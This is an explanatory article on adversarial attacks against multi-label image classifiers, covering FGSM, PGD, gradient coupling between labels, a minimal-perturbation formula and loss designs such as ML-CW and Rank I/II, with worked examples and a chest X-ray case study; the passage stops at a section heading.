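# Adversarial attacks on multi-label image classifiers

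## Multi-label classifiers and what it means to attack one

A multi-label image classifier is a neural network that predicts, separately for each label on a fixed list, whether that label applies to a picture. Given a photograph of a car on a sunny street, a classifier with the labels "car", "night" and "rain" should output yes, no and no. An adversarial attack adds a small perturbation to the pixels, usually too faint for a person to notice, that changes some of these outputs. In this example, the attacker wants the classifier to output "yes" for "night" and "rain" while still outputting "yes" for "car". *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, in which the attacker wants a picture of a car driving through rain by day to be classified as a car driving at night with no rain.

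*Rethinking Multi-Label Image Classification With Deep Learning* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists autonomous driving and disease diagnosis among the uses of multi-label classifiers. But most research on adversarial attacks has dealt with single-label classifiers, which assign exactly one class to each image.

### From pixels to a yes or no for each label

The network does most of its work once, for all labels together. A stack of shared layers turns the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and from that one list the network computes a score for each label. In the model that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Label Image Recognition with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built, a picture of 448 × 448 pixels becomes a vector φ of 2,048 features. The score of label i is a weighted sum of them, z_i = w_i · φ. This raw score is the label's logit, and the unit that carries it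 is the label's output node. A sigmoid function then turns the logit into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so with the usual threshold of 0.5, a positive logit means "present" and a negative one means "absent". Suppose the sunny street produces logits of 2 for "car", −3 for "night" and −1 for "rain". The probabilities are 0.88, 0.05 and 0.27, which need not add up to one. The attacker has to raise the logit of "night" by a little more than 3 and that of "rain" by a little more than 1, while keeping the logit of "car" above zero. Training also treats each label separately, since the usual loss, binary cross-entropy, adds up one penalty per label.

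A single-label classifier ends in a softmax instead:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

A softmax puts all the logits in the denominator of every probability, so the classes compete. A softmax over the same three logits gives "car" a probability of 0.95. Raising only the logit of "night" from −3 to 3 lowers "car" to 0.27, whereas with sigmoids "car" would stay at 0.88. Someone attacking a softmax classifier therefore only has to push up the class they want, and as Tondi and colleagues note, the other outputs go down as a result. In a multi-label classifier, by contrast, an attack on one label may change none of the others, several of them or all of them, as Mahmood and Elhamifar point out in *Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks*. The sigmoids are independent of one another, but their logits all come from shared layers.

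A multi-label classifier can also be wrong in many more ways. A single-label classifier with 20 classes has 19 possible wrong answers, while a classifier with 20 separate labels has 2^20 − 1, more than a million. Chen and colleagues observe that some label combinations almost never occur in the physical world, but the sigmoids don't exclude them, so a network with separate outputs for "sunny" and "rain" can predict both. A designer can avoid this clash by using a single output for sunny or rainy, which is how Tondi and colleagues describe such attributes.

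### Perturbations and how attackers compute them

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why a faint change to the pixels can move a logit by 3. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, w · x. Adding a perturbation η changes the score by w · η. If the attacker may change each value by at most ε, the score rises most when every value moves by the full ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then rises by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of values. This total grows with n even though no value changes by more than ε, and a 224 × 224 colour picture has 150,528 values. Real networks are more complicated, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like a weighted sum for the same reasoning to apply. In their best-known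 demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed a network's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon".

That limit on the change to any single value is a limit on the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change anywhere in the picture. The other common measure, the L2 norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.007 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.007 and an L2 norm of about 2.7. An attacker with an L2 limit of 2.7 could instead make strong changes to a small patch. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size the attacker allows, and its value means little without the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

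For a real network the gradient takes the place of the weights w. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights; an attack leaves the weights alone, computes how the loss L changes with each pixel, and adjusts the pixels. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

This raises the loss on the correct answer y, and the attacker does not care which wrong answer comes out. To steer towards a chosen answer t, the attacker subtracts:

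x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes this version as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for t, under an L-infinity limit. In the sunny street example, t is the vector of target answers (yes to all three labels), and L is the sum of the three penalties.

One long step relies on the gradient staying the same along the way, which it rarely does. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

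x_(k+1) = Π[ x_k − α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_k, t)) ]

The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings the picture back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. For an L-infinity budget, this means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The software library *Torchattacks* (2020) starts from a random point inside the budget and supports both norms.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the main reason for trusting PGD as a test. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses for each picture clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from two small single-label datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the loss to maximise is obvious. In the multi-label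 case, the attacker has to choose the loss first, and a loss that changes two labels while holding a third in place can push the same pixels in opposite directions.

All of this assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, but can query the classifier and observe its outputs, or compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope it also works on the real one.

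### The formal definitions

Much of the later work builds on the definitions in *Multi-Label Adversarial Perturbations* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2019). Let L now be the set of all labels (no longer the loss), let y_i be +1 if label i applies to the picture x and −1 if it does not, and let h_i(x) be the classifier's answer for that label. The paper assumes that the classifier gets every label right before the attack; if it does not, one can drop the labels it got wrong.

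An untargeted adversarial example is then a picture x′ that is close to x, has the same true labels as x, and gets at least one wrong answer: h_i(x′) ≠ y_i for some i. For a targeted one the attacker also names two sets of labels that do not overlap. The target labels A must flip and the protected labels B must stay. Whatever remains, C, is free, and the attacker accepts any outcome there. In its strictest form the task is to find the smallest perturbation r that does this:

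minimise ‖r‖ subject to h_a(x + r) = −y_a for every a in A, and h_b(x + r) = y_b for every b in B

Each label has only two values, so choosing a target label also determines its new value. For the sunny street, the target set A is {night, rain} and the protected set B is {car}. If the classifier also has a label "sunny", the attacker must decide whether to target it, protect it or leave it free. Targeting it would turn it off, which is consistent with "night" and "rain". Protecting it would require the classifier to report a sunny, rainy night, and leaving it free would allow either value.

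Other researchers, including Mahmood and Elhamifar, fix the budget ε in advance and look for the perturbation within it that best produces the outputs the attacker wants. Researchers largely judge these attacks by how often they succeed at a given ε, and minimising attacks by how small their perturbations are.

Papers use "untargeted" more loosely than these definitions suggest. Song and colleagues require only one wrong label, while other untargeted attacks try to make as many labels wrong as possible. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses the word for an attack that aims to make a classifier wrong about every disease the patient has. Under the definitions above, that attack would be targeted, with all the positive labels in A and no labels protected.

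An attack requires x′ to have the same true labels as x. The perturbed photograph still shows a car on a sunny street. If someone darkened the sky and painted in raindrops until a person would call it a rainy night, the classifier would be right to label it that way, and there would be no attack. Experimenters seldom check this condition directly. They keep the perturbation small and assume that a small change cannot alter what the picture shows. Mądry and colleagues chose their perturbation budget as a stand-in for how similar two images look to a person, and they left fuller notions of similarity to future research.

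### Where label correlation comes from

Some labels often occur together in photographs, and others rarely do. Chen and colleagues measured this by counting. If label i occurs in N_i training pictures and labels i and j occur together in M_ij of them, then the probability of j given i is M_ij / N_i. This can differ from the probability of i given j. A picture with a surfboard very probably has a person in it, while most pictures of people have no surfboard. A network trained on such data learns these regularities even if nobody intended it to. Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting errors as contextual bias, in which classifiers give high scores to absent objects because the objects that usually appear with them are present, and low scores to objects that are present in an unusual setting.

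Shared features also tie labels together through the classifier's weight vectors. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, pictures of a single animal train the weight vectors for "cat" and "dog" to point in clearly different directions. A picture with both animals has only one feature vector, which must lie close to both weight vectors, so training on such pictures pulls the two together. When Zhu and colleagues plotted the weight vectors of typical models on the MS-COCO dataset, pictures with combined labels had shifted the vectors away from the centres of their own clusters of pictures. If two weight vectors point in similar directions, a change in the features that raises one logit will tend to raise the other. At the pixel level, this is gradient coupling, meaning that the gradients of the two outputs overlap and a step that changes one output also changes the other.

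Some designers build relations between labels into the model because they improve accuracy. The best-known example is ML-GCN, by Chen and colleagues. It starts with a word embedding for each label, a list of 300 numbers that represents the label's name, and links label i to label j wherever the probability of j given i is at least 0.4. Two layers of a graph network then mix each label's numbers with those of the labels it links to, producing the weight vector w_i. The weights for "surfboard" therefore depend partly on the embedding for "person". After training, though, these weights are the same for every picture, and each label still has its own sigmoid and threshold. An attacker on ML-GCN has to deal with correlated weights, but the model has no rule that rejects impossible combinations of labels. Some later models, which Zhu and colleagues survey, compute the links separately for each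 picture.

This kind of correlation, such as a surfboard tending to appear with a person, differs from semantic consistency. Semantic consistency concerns relations that hold in every image because of what the labels mean, such as a car being a vehicle.

### Datasets and measures

Four public datasets recur in this research. The figures are those that Zhu and colleagues give.

| Dataset | Labels | Training pictures | Pictures for testing |
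|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 20 | 5,011 | 4,952 |
| MS-COCO 2014 | 80 | 82,081 | 40,137 |
| NUS-WIDE | 81 | 150,000 | 59,347 |
| OpenImages (v6) | 9,600 | 9,000,000 | 125,436 |

The labels in PASCAL VOC and MS-COCO name objects, so attacks on weather and lighting labels, like the one on the sunny street, have to be tested on other data. Most labels are absent from most pictures. Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, treat this imbalance as typical of multi-label data. According to *PVLR* (2024), an average VOC 2007 picture has 1.4 positive labels out of 20, and an average MS-COCO picture has about 2.9 out of 80.

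Song and colleagues score their attacks with Hamming loss, the share of individual label decisions that are wrong. A useless classifier that marked every label absent would have a Hamming loss of only 0.07 on VOC 2007. In a targeted attack, "wrong" means different from what the attacker wanted, so a lower value is better for the attacker. The success rate is stricter when it counts an attack as a success only if every target label has flipped and every protected label has stayed the same. With 20 labels, a Hamming loss of 0.05 means an average of one wrong label per picture, so the success rate could still be zero.

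A reported Hamming loss can therefore mislead unless the reader knows which labels it covers. Song and colleagues ran a one-step FGSM attack on 1,000 images from VOC 2007, with two target labels and 18 protected labels per image. The Hamming loss was 0.006 on the protected labels and 0.90 on the target labels, so the attack changed almost none of the protected labels but also failed to flip nine out of ten target labels. Averaged over all 20 labels, the loss is just under 0.10, which on its own would make this failed attack look successful.

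## Why several labels are harder to set than one

An attacker who wants to set several labels at once faces three difficulties. Each label has its own sigmoid output, so raising one label's score does not automatically lower the others. With n labels there are 2^n possible label combinations, and the attacker wants a particular one. Every label also depends on the same pixels, so a perturbation that changes one output usually changes others too. This effect, called gradient coupling, causes most of the difficulty, although it sometimes helps the attacker.

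### No automatic help from the other outputs

A targeted attack on a single-label classifier with 20 classes has to meet 19 conditions, because the logit of the chosen class must end up above each of the other 19. A targeted attack that specifies the output for all 20 labels of a multi-label classifier has to meet 20 conditions, because each logit must end up on the right side of zero. The single-label attacker can usually meet all 19 conditions by raising one logit far enough, but in a multi-label classifier, raising the logit for "night" doesn't help to set "rain" unless the two are coupled.

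The side effects of a perturbation also matter more when there are several labels. A softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 4 to every logit doesn't change its output. In a multi-label classifier that thresholds each logit at 0, the same perturbation switches on every label whose logit was between −4 and 0.

In a single-label experiment on traffic signs, Tondi and colleagues compared their own attack, which adjusts all the logits together, with the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses only the logits of the target class and its strongest rival. The success rates were similar, at 81% for their attack and 82% for Carlini–Wagner. Carlini–Wagner needed only about half the distortion, but it took about half an hour per picture instead of seven seconds. Tondi and colleagues attribute the lower distortion to its focus on the target output, which they call an effective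 strategy when only one class is right. They consider it far from optimal for multi-label classifiers, where all the logits matter.

### Over a million possible answers

The 20 labels of VOC 2007 allow 2^20 = 1,048,576 different outputs, and the 80 labels of MS-COCO allow about 1.2 × 10^24. VOC 2007 has only 5,011 training pictures, so at least 99.5% of its possible label combinations have no training example.

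Once the attacker has chosen a combination, the attack has to meet only 20 conditions, one per label, and does not need to search through a million combinations. The number of combinations matters more for attacks that imitate example pictures. Layerwise Origin-Target Synthesis (LOTS), for instance, changes a picture until the network's internal values match those of pictures that already have the wanted answer. To use it on VOC 2012, Tondi and colleagues took up to 20 pictures with the wanted combination of labels and averaged their logits to get a target. LOTS cannot target a combination that has no example pictures.

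Even with examples, the attack reached the full combination for only 66% of the pictures. About 98% of the individual labels matched the target, but the targets differed from the original labels in only about two places out of 20, so leaving the pictures unchanged would have scored about 89%. Tondi and colleagues suggest that averaging the logits may be the problem. A crowded street and a football match both count as "person", but the average of their logits may not correspond to any plausible picture.

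The number of combinations also limits what an experiment can show. A picture with 20 labels has 190 ways to flip exactly two of them and 184,756 ways to flip exactly ten. Tondi and colleagues tested 200 pictures per setting with one target combination each, so their success rates average over a tiny sample of the possible targets. Some untested targets may be much easier or harder to reach, and researchers can estimate which from the coupling between outputs.

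### How moving one logit moves another

Tondi and colleagues write that raising or lowering some output nodes "may change the values taken by the other nodes in an unpredictable way". But a white-box attacker can calculate these changes when the perturbation is small.

Let g_i be the gradient of logit i with respect to the pixels. A small perturbation δ changes that logit by about g_i · δ. Stacking the gradients as the rows of a matrix gives the Jacobian J, and the changes in all the logits are then, to first order,

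Δz ≈ J δ

Suppose the attacker takes a step along the gradient of "night", so that δ = s · g_night. The logit of "night" rises by s · ‖g_night‖², and the logit of "rain" changes by s · (g_rain · g_night). The "rain" logit therefore rises if the dot product of the two gradients is positive, falls if it is negative, and stays the same if it is zero. Dividing the dot product by the product of the two gradients' lengths gives their cosine, which measures the coupling on a scale from −1 to 1.

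The attacker can also start from the other end and ask for the smallest perturbation that produces a given set of changes. Let t now be the list of wanted logit changes (no longer the target answers). Any perturbation splits into two parts, a combination of the gradients and a remainder at right angles to all of them. The remainder moves no logit but adds to the length, so the shortest perturbation has no remainder and must have the form δ = Jᵀa for some list of weights a. Putting this into J δ = t gives J Jᵀ a = t, and solving for a gives

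δ = Jᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ t, with squared length ‖δ‖² = tᵀ (J Jᵀ)⁻¹ t

Tondi and colleagues derive this formula as the first step of their attack, JMA. The matrix J Jᵀ contains the dot products between all pairs of gradients. For 20 labels it has 400 entries, regardless of the number of pixels, and it contains everything about the coupling that affects the L2 norm of the perturbation.

The formula needs J Jᵀ to have an inverse, and it has none if one gradient is a linear combination of the others. If "night" and "dark" had parallel gradients, no small step could raise one without changing the other. Tondi and colleagues found that the inverse always existed when their attack took few iterations, but occasionally did not in longer runs.

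### Night, rain and car

Take a photograph with logits of −3 for "night", −2 for "rain" and +1.2 for "car", so that the classifier reports only the car. To keep the arithmetic simple, let all three gradients have length 1. Let the dot product be 0.8 for "night" and "rain", −0.5 for "night" and "car", and −0.4 for "rain" and "car". Then

J Jᵀ =
[ 1, 0.8, −0.5 ]
[ 0.8, 1, −0.4 ]
[ −0.5, −0.4, 1 ]

The shortest step that brings "night" to its threshold follows the gradient of "night" and has length 3.00. It changes "rain" by 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 and "car" by 3 × (−0.5) = −1.5. The attacker wanted to change only "night", but the step also turns "rain" on, at +0.4, and "car" off, at −0.3.

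To change only the "night" logit, the attacker sets t = (3, 0, 0). The formula gives a squared length of 28, so the perturbation has length 5.29. The table also covers the cases where the attacker holds only one of the other two logits fixed.

| Perturbation | Length | night | rain | car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −3 | −2 | +1.2 |
| Shortest that brings "night" to 0 | 3.00 | 0 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
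| Same, with "car" held exactly | 3.46 | 0 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| Same, with "rain" held exactly | 5.00 | 0 | −2 | −0.3 |
| Same, with both held exactly | 5.29 | 0 | −2 | +1.2 |

Most of the extra perturbation length comes from keeping the "rain" score fixed. To do this, the attacker must remove the part of the "night" gradient that lies along the "rain" gradient. The cosine of the two gradients is 0.8, so the remaining part has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, and moving one unit along it raises "night" by only 0.6. In general, holding one other label fixed multiplies the required perturbation length by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the cosine of the two gradients. This factor is 1.15 at a cosine of 0.5, 3.2 at 0.95 and 7.1 at 0.99. It doesn't depend on the sign of c.

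The sign does matter when the attacker wants to move both labels. With a cosine of 0.8, raising "night" and "rain" by one unit each takes a perturbation of length 1.05, compared with 1.41 if the gradients were at right angles. Raising "night" by one unit while lowering "rain" by one takes 3.16, three times as much as raising both. The difficulty of a target therefore depends on which labels the attacker wants to combine as well as how many.

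On a 224 × 224 colour picture, a perturbation of length 3.00 corresponds to changing every value by 0.0077, on a scale from 0 to 1, and one of length 5.29 to changing every value by 0.0136. Keeping the scores for "rain" and "car" exactly fixed is stricter than most attackers need. The "rain" score could rise by almost 2 and the "car" score could fall by almost 1.2 without changing either answer. The smallest perturbation that gets all three answers right therefore has a length between 3.00 and 5.29.

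### Why the calculation fails over larger steps

All of these numbers are based on the assumption that the gradients stay the same as the perturbation grows. This is nearly true close to the original image and less true further away.

One reason is curvature. The calculated change in a logit grows in proportion to the length of the step, while the leading error grows with the square of the length. Suppose the error for "car" is 0.05 times the squared length. After a step of length 0.5, the error is only about 0.01. After a step of length 3, it is 0.45, so "car" ends at +0.15 instead of the calculated −0.3, and the label the attacker expected to remove remains. An error in the other direction could flip a label that looked safe.

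Many image networks also contain units that output zero unless their input is positive. As the picture changes, some of these units switch on or off, which abruptly changes the gradients and the dot products in J Jᵀ. Two outputs that were barely coupled at the original picture may become strongly coupled after a small change to it.

Saturation adds a further error for an attacker who works with probabilities instead of logits. At a logit of −3, the sigmoid is almost flat, with a probability of 0.047 and a slope of 0.045. Extending that slope in a straight line gives a rise of about 10 in the logit for "night" to reach a probability of 0.5, when the required rise is 3. Tondi and colleagues apply their attack to the logits, so the final sigmoid has no effect, although units inside the network can still saturate.

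A white-box attacker can get every logit exactly by running the network once on the perturbed picture, and can then compute the new gradients. A long step is unpredictable only in the sense that the attacker cannot work out in advance, from the original picture alone, what all the labels will be after it. An attacker without access to the gradients cannot calculate the effect of even a small step this way.

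The experiments of Tondi and colleagues show roughly how far the calculation holds. Their attack first tries the whole calculated perturbation. If this fails, it takes a small step in that direction and recalculates. On VOC 2012, with targets about two labels away from the original, one setting of the attack needed 6.42 updates on average. Six of these belong to a final search that shrinks the perturbation. That leaves an average of 0.42 extra steps, so at least 58% of the pictures needed no recalculation.

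A single step was no longer enough when more labels had to be flipped. At the same step size, the average number of updates rose from 7.5 for about two labels to 245 for ten and 1,484 for all twenty. These averages cover only successful attacks, and the kind of target also changed. The two-label targets were combinations that occur in the dataset, whereas the ten-label targets came from flipping labels at random, which produces combinations such as a car picture relabelled as a cow, a sheep and a potted plant. The type of network also mattered. For ten labels at the same step size, a classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, needed only 23 updates.

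Song and colleagues had concluded earlier that one-step methods are poor at producing multi-label adversarial examples. The FGSM attack that left nine out of ten target labels unflipped on VOC 2007 failed about as often on VOC 2012, as did a version with the L2 norm. Tondi and colleagues had high one-step success on the same type of network, Inception v3, but they used a different method. The one-step attacks of Song and colleagues follow the gradient of a single summed loss, which does not correct for the coupling between labels, while the formula above solves for the change in each logit. Song and colleagues also limited the step size and drew their target labels at random, so comparing the two results does not isolate the effect of the formula. Still, the failure of a summed gradient does not prove that one-step attacks can never work.

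### Label correlation and gradient coupling are different things

Whether labels move together under attack depends on their gradient coupling, which varies with the model and the picture and changes as the attack proceeds. Label correlation is measured over the whole dataset and is the same for every picture, so labels that often appear together in photographs may not move together under attack.

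For a classifier whose logits are weighted sums of shared features, z_i = w_i · φ, the link between the two is visible in the algebra. The dot product of two gradients is

g_i · g_j = w_iᵀ K w_j

where K is the table of dot products between the pixel gradients of the features themselves. Weight vectors that training has pulled together tend to increase the coupling. But K also plays a part, and it depends on the picture. Two labels with weight vectors at right angles can still be coupled if their features depend on the same pixels. Conversely, "car" and "road" may occur together in most street scenes and yet be almost uncoupled, if the network detects them from different regions of the picture.

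An attack on one label can leave a closely linked label unchanged while changing a less closely linked one. Mahmood and Elhamifar attacked the label "bicycle" in a picture for which the classifier also reported "vehicle", "wheeled vehicle" and "person". Every bicycle is a vehicle, so no link in the data could be stronger. The attack turned off "bicycle", but "vehicle" and "wheeled vehicle" stayed on at every budget below 0.2, while "person" changed once the budget exceeded 0.125. Although this is a single picture, and the logit of "vehicle" may have fallen a long way without crossing its threshold, the attacker could not have predicted from the data which label would flip first.

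Mahmood and Elhamifar also counted how many unrelated labels flip when the attacker doesn't try to keep them fixed. They excluded labels related in meaning to the target, such as "vehicle" for "bicycle". With one target label and a budget of 0.01, the attack flipped 4.9% of the unrelated labels of an ML-GCN classifier on PASCAL VOC and 1.5% on NUS-WIDE. On OpenImages, with a different classifier and a budget of 0.05, it flipped 0.47%. The three label lists had 35, 116 and 9,600 entries, including broader categories that Mahmood and Elhamifar had added to the first two, so this amounts to one or two labels on each of the smaller datasets and around 45 on OpenImages, despite the lower percentage. The attack was also rewarded for pushing the target label well past its threshold, so a perturbation that stopped at the threshold would probably have disturbed fewer labels.

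Mahmood and Elhamifar suspect that the cause is spurious correlations between labels, which models learn during training. If two labels are strongly linked, the gradient for changing one opposes the gradient for holding the other fixed. They measured such conflicts on OpenImages, but the conflicts could equally well arise from features that happen to depend on the same pixels. Testing this hypothesis would require training similar models on data with stronger and weaker label correlations and comparing their gradients.

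### What an attack did to the outputs of a chest X-ray model

In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined the relations between labels in a model's outputs. They attacked CheXNet, which gives a separate answer for each of 14 chest diseases. The study's other models, for skin cancer and diabetic eye disease, were single-label. The chest images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients.

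In one example, CheXNet correctly identified effusion (95% probability), cardiomegaly (97%) and atelectasis (73%) in an X-ray. Xu and colleagues then ran a PGD attack targeting hernia and mass. The probabilities of those two labels rose to 92% and 98%, and those of the three original diseases fell to about 2% or less.

For the wider comparison, Xu and colleagues perturbed 22,433 test X-rays with four steps of PGD and an L-infinity budget of 4/255. They counted how often CheXNet predicted each pair of diseases together before and after the attack, and drew the counts as a circle of diseases joined by bands, leaving out pairs with counts of 3,000 or less. The bands were much thicker after the attack, and appearances of "Infiltration" rose from 38,000 to 210,000. Xu and colleagues concluded that the attack had strengthened the correlation between labels and even created new connections.

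The two totals for "Infiltration" may be sums over all the pairs that include it, since both are larger than 22,433 and so cannot be numbers of X-rays. If so, the classifier predicted "Infiltration" together with an average of 1.7 other diseases per X-ray before the attack and 9.4 afterwards.

Such a rise shows that the attack changed the outputs drastically, but not that the labels became more dependent on one another. Pair counts also rise when the individual labels become more common. If a classifier reports each of two diseases in 10% of X-rays, independently of each other, it will report both in 1%. If an attack raises each to 60% and the labels remain independent, the classifier will report both in 36%, and the band between them will be 36 times as thick. Separating the two effects would require comparing each pair count with the number expected from the individual frequencies if the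 labels were independent.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the attack works by lowering the classifier's loss on irrelevant labels, which would switch on many absent diseases at once. This would also explain the thicker bands, even if the links were no tighter. The counts also don't measure gradient coupling, because a PGD attack can push each of the 14 labels directly towards a wrong answer. To observe the coupling, an experimenter would have to attack one disease label, leave the other 13 out of the loss and record how their predictions change.

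### When more labels make an attack easier

Multi-label classifiers are harder to attack than single-label ones when the attacker wants a particular combination of labels. Song and colleagues define an untargeted attack as successful if it makes any label wrong, so in that case having more labels helps the attacker.

To first order, the shortest perturbation that brings label i to its threshold has length |z_i| / ‖g_i‖. An untargeted attacker can choose the label with the smallest distance. In the street photograph the distances are 3 for "night", 2 for "rain" and 1.2 for "car", so a perturbation of length 1.2 is enough, and any side effects on the other labels only add to the damage. Adding another label to the same model can never increase the minimum, because it gives the attacker one more option. With a softmax over the same three logits and gradients, the attacker would need a perturbation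 of length 1.91 to bring another class level with "car", although a network trained with a softmax would have different logits.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless describe the multi-label classifier as harder to attack than the single-label ones. Under the same four-step PGD attack, the accuracy of the single-label skin cancer and eye disease models fell from just under 90% to zero, while the multi-label CheXNet's fell from 86.5% to 45.5%. These figures are hard to compare. If CheXNet's accuracy counts individual label decisions, as the high starting value for 14 diseases suggests, then the attacked model still got an average of seven or eight of the 14 labels wrong per X-ray. An untargeted attacker, who needs only one wrong label, would count nearly all of those X-rays as successes.

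Coupling also affects single-label attacks. Suppose a softmax classifier produces the same three logits for the street photograph, and the attacker wants "night" to overtake "car". The shortest step that makes the two logits equal has length 2.42 and leaves both at −0.9. But it also raises "rain" from −2 to −0.32, so the classifier outputs "rain". Because the cosine between "night" and "rain" is 0.8, separating them takes extra effort whatever function comes after the logits. Multi-label attackers meet this problem more often, because every label has its own threshold and a side effect counts even when it doesn't produce a new highest score.

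Song and colleagues excluded from their experiments multi-label models that consist of a separate classifier for each label, arguing that single-label attacks can easily defeat them. That is true for one label at a time, but an attacker who wants to set several labels still has only one picture to perturb. The formula for the shortest perturbation still applies, with each row of J coming from a different network. The coupling might be much weaker, since two random directions in a space of 150,528 pixel values have a typical cosine of only about 0.003. However, networks trained on the same pictures do not have random gradients. Xu and colleagues cite earlier findings that a single perturbation can fool several networks, which suggests that the gradients of separately trained classifiers can overlap.

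## Attacks that give each label its own loss term

The most direct way to attack several labels at once is to give each target label and each protected label a penalty that stays high while the classifier's answer differs from the one the attacker wants. Free labels get no penalty. The attacker then changes the pixels to reduce the sum of the penalties. Most gradient attacks on single-label classifiers carry over to this setting with few changes. Song and colleagues adapted four of them, designed two more that work on the ranking of the labels, and compared all six on the same type of classifier.

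### Multi-label FGSM

The multi-label form of FGSM uses a cross-entropy term for each label. A label with probability p adds −ln p to the total loss if the attacker wants it present, and −ln(1 − p) if the attacker wants it absent. The attacker takes a single FGSM step to lower the total loss. A variant, the fast gradient method (FGM), divides the gradient by its L2 norm instead of taking its sign, so the pixels with the most influence change the most.

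The gradient of this total is a weighted sum of the gradients of the labels' logits. Each label's weight is the slope of its penalty at its current logit, as van Thiel shows in *Champagne Taste on a Beer Budget*. In the street photograph example, the logits are −3 for "night", −2 for "rain" and +1.2 for "car", and the attacker wants to turn on "night" and leave the other two labels unchanged. The table gives the weight of each logit's gradient for cross-entropy and for the hinge penalty of ML-CW, which is described below.

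| Label | Wanted | Probability | Weight, cross-entropy | Weight, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| night | present | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.045 |
| rain | absent | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0 |
| car | present | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0 |

"Rain" has a small weight because its answer is still right, but its gradient has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the gradient of "night". If the gradients stay the same, an FGM step long enough to bring "night" to its threshold raises the "rain" logit by 2.2. "Rain" crosses its own threshold before "night" does, so no step length gives the wanted answer.

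Many small steps along the same loss do work in this example. As the probability of "rain" rises, its weight also rises, which changes the direction of the step. The logit of "rain" levels off at about −0.5, and the logit of "night" then crosses zero while "rain" is still off.

### ML-CW

ML-CW, the multi-label version of the Carlini–Wagner attack, replaces cross-entropy with a hinge, a penalty that falls in a straight line to zero and stays there. Let s_i be +1 if the attacker wants label i present and −1 if absent, and let p_i be its probability. For a classifier with a threshold of 0.5, the attacker looks for the perturbation r that minimises

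‖r‖ + λ · Σ_i max(0, s_i · (0.5 − p_i(x + r)))

The sum runs over the target and protected labels. In the street photograph, "night" starts with a penalty of 0.45 and the other two labels start with none. A protected label therefore affects the direction only after it flips, and a target label affects it only until its score crosses the threshold.

The weight λ sets how much the label penalties count relative to the size of the perturbation. If λ is too small, the total loss is lowest when the image is nearly unchanged, even though the label penalties remain. If λ is too large, the perturbation is larger than necessary. Song and colleagues search for λ by starting at 100,000 and trying ten values, with up to 1,000 descent steps for each. After each attempt, the search multiplies λ by ten or halves it, depending on whether the attempt succeeded. It keeps the perturbation that matches the most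 target labels, or the smallest of these if there is a tie.

ML-CW favors smaller perturbations but has no perturbation budget. Van Thiel objects that the attacker therefore has no explicit control over the perturbation's size. In Van Thiel's example, ML-CW attacked Query2Label, a transformer-based classifier, and flipped 78 of the 80 MS-COCO labels for a street picture with a person and a fire hydrant, but the perturbation was visible.

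### Rank I and Rank II

Some models output a ranking of labels, and an attacker may not know where the threshold lies. For these cases, Song and colleagues designed two attacks that compare labels with each other. Rank I requires only that every label the attacker wants present scores at least as high as every label the attacker wants absent. With no free labels, its loss is

‖r‖ + λ · max(0, max_α e^(p_α) − min_β e^(p_β))

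where α runs over the labels wanted absent and β over those wanted present. The exponential makes large ranking errors cost more. A fuller version averages the penalty over all such pairs, but Song and colleagues compare only the highest-scoring unwanted label with the lowest-scoring wanted one, which saves time when there are many labels. If there are free labels, further terms place their scores between the two groups.

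A three-label example from the paper shows how this can fail. A picture has the second and third labels but not the first, and the classifier gives the three labels probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.99. The attacker wants to remove the second label and keep the third. The third label already scores higher than the two the attacker wants absent, which meets the ranking requirement, so the penalty is zero. The best perturbation is then no change to the picture, which leaves the second label at 0.98.

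Rank II adds two requirements. A label that the attacker turns off must score no higher than any label that was already absent, and a label that the attacker turns on must score no lower than any that was already present. In the example, the second label must now score no higher than the first, so the loss starts with a penalty of e^0.98 − e^0.01, or about 1.65 before weighting. The natural way to remove this penalty is to push the second label down towards 0.01, but because the loss has no threshold, probabilities of 0.985, 0.98 and 0.99 would also satisfy every requirement, with all three labels present.

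*TkML-AP* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) attacks classifiers that output the k top-ranked labels, for a fixed k. It moves chosen labels into the top k or moves the true labels out.

### The comparison on VOC 2007 and VOC 2012

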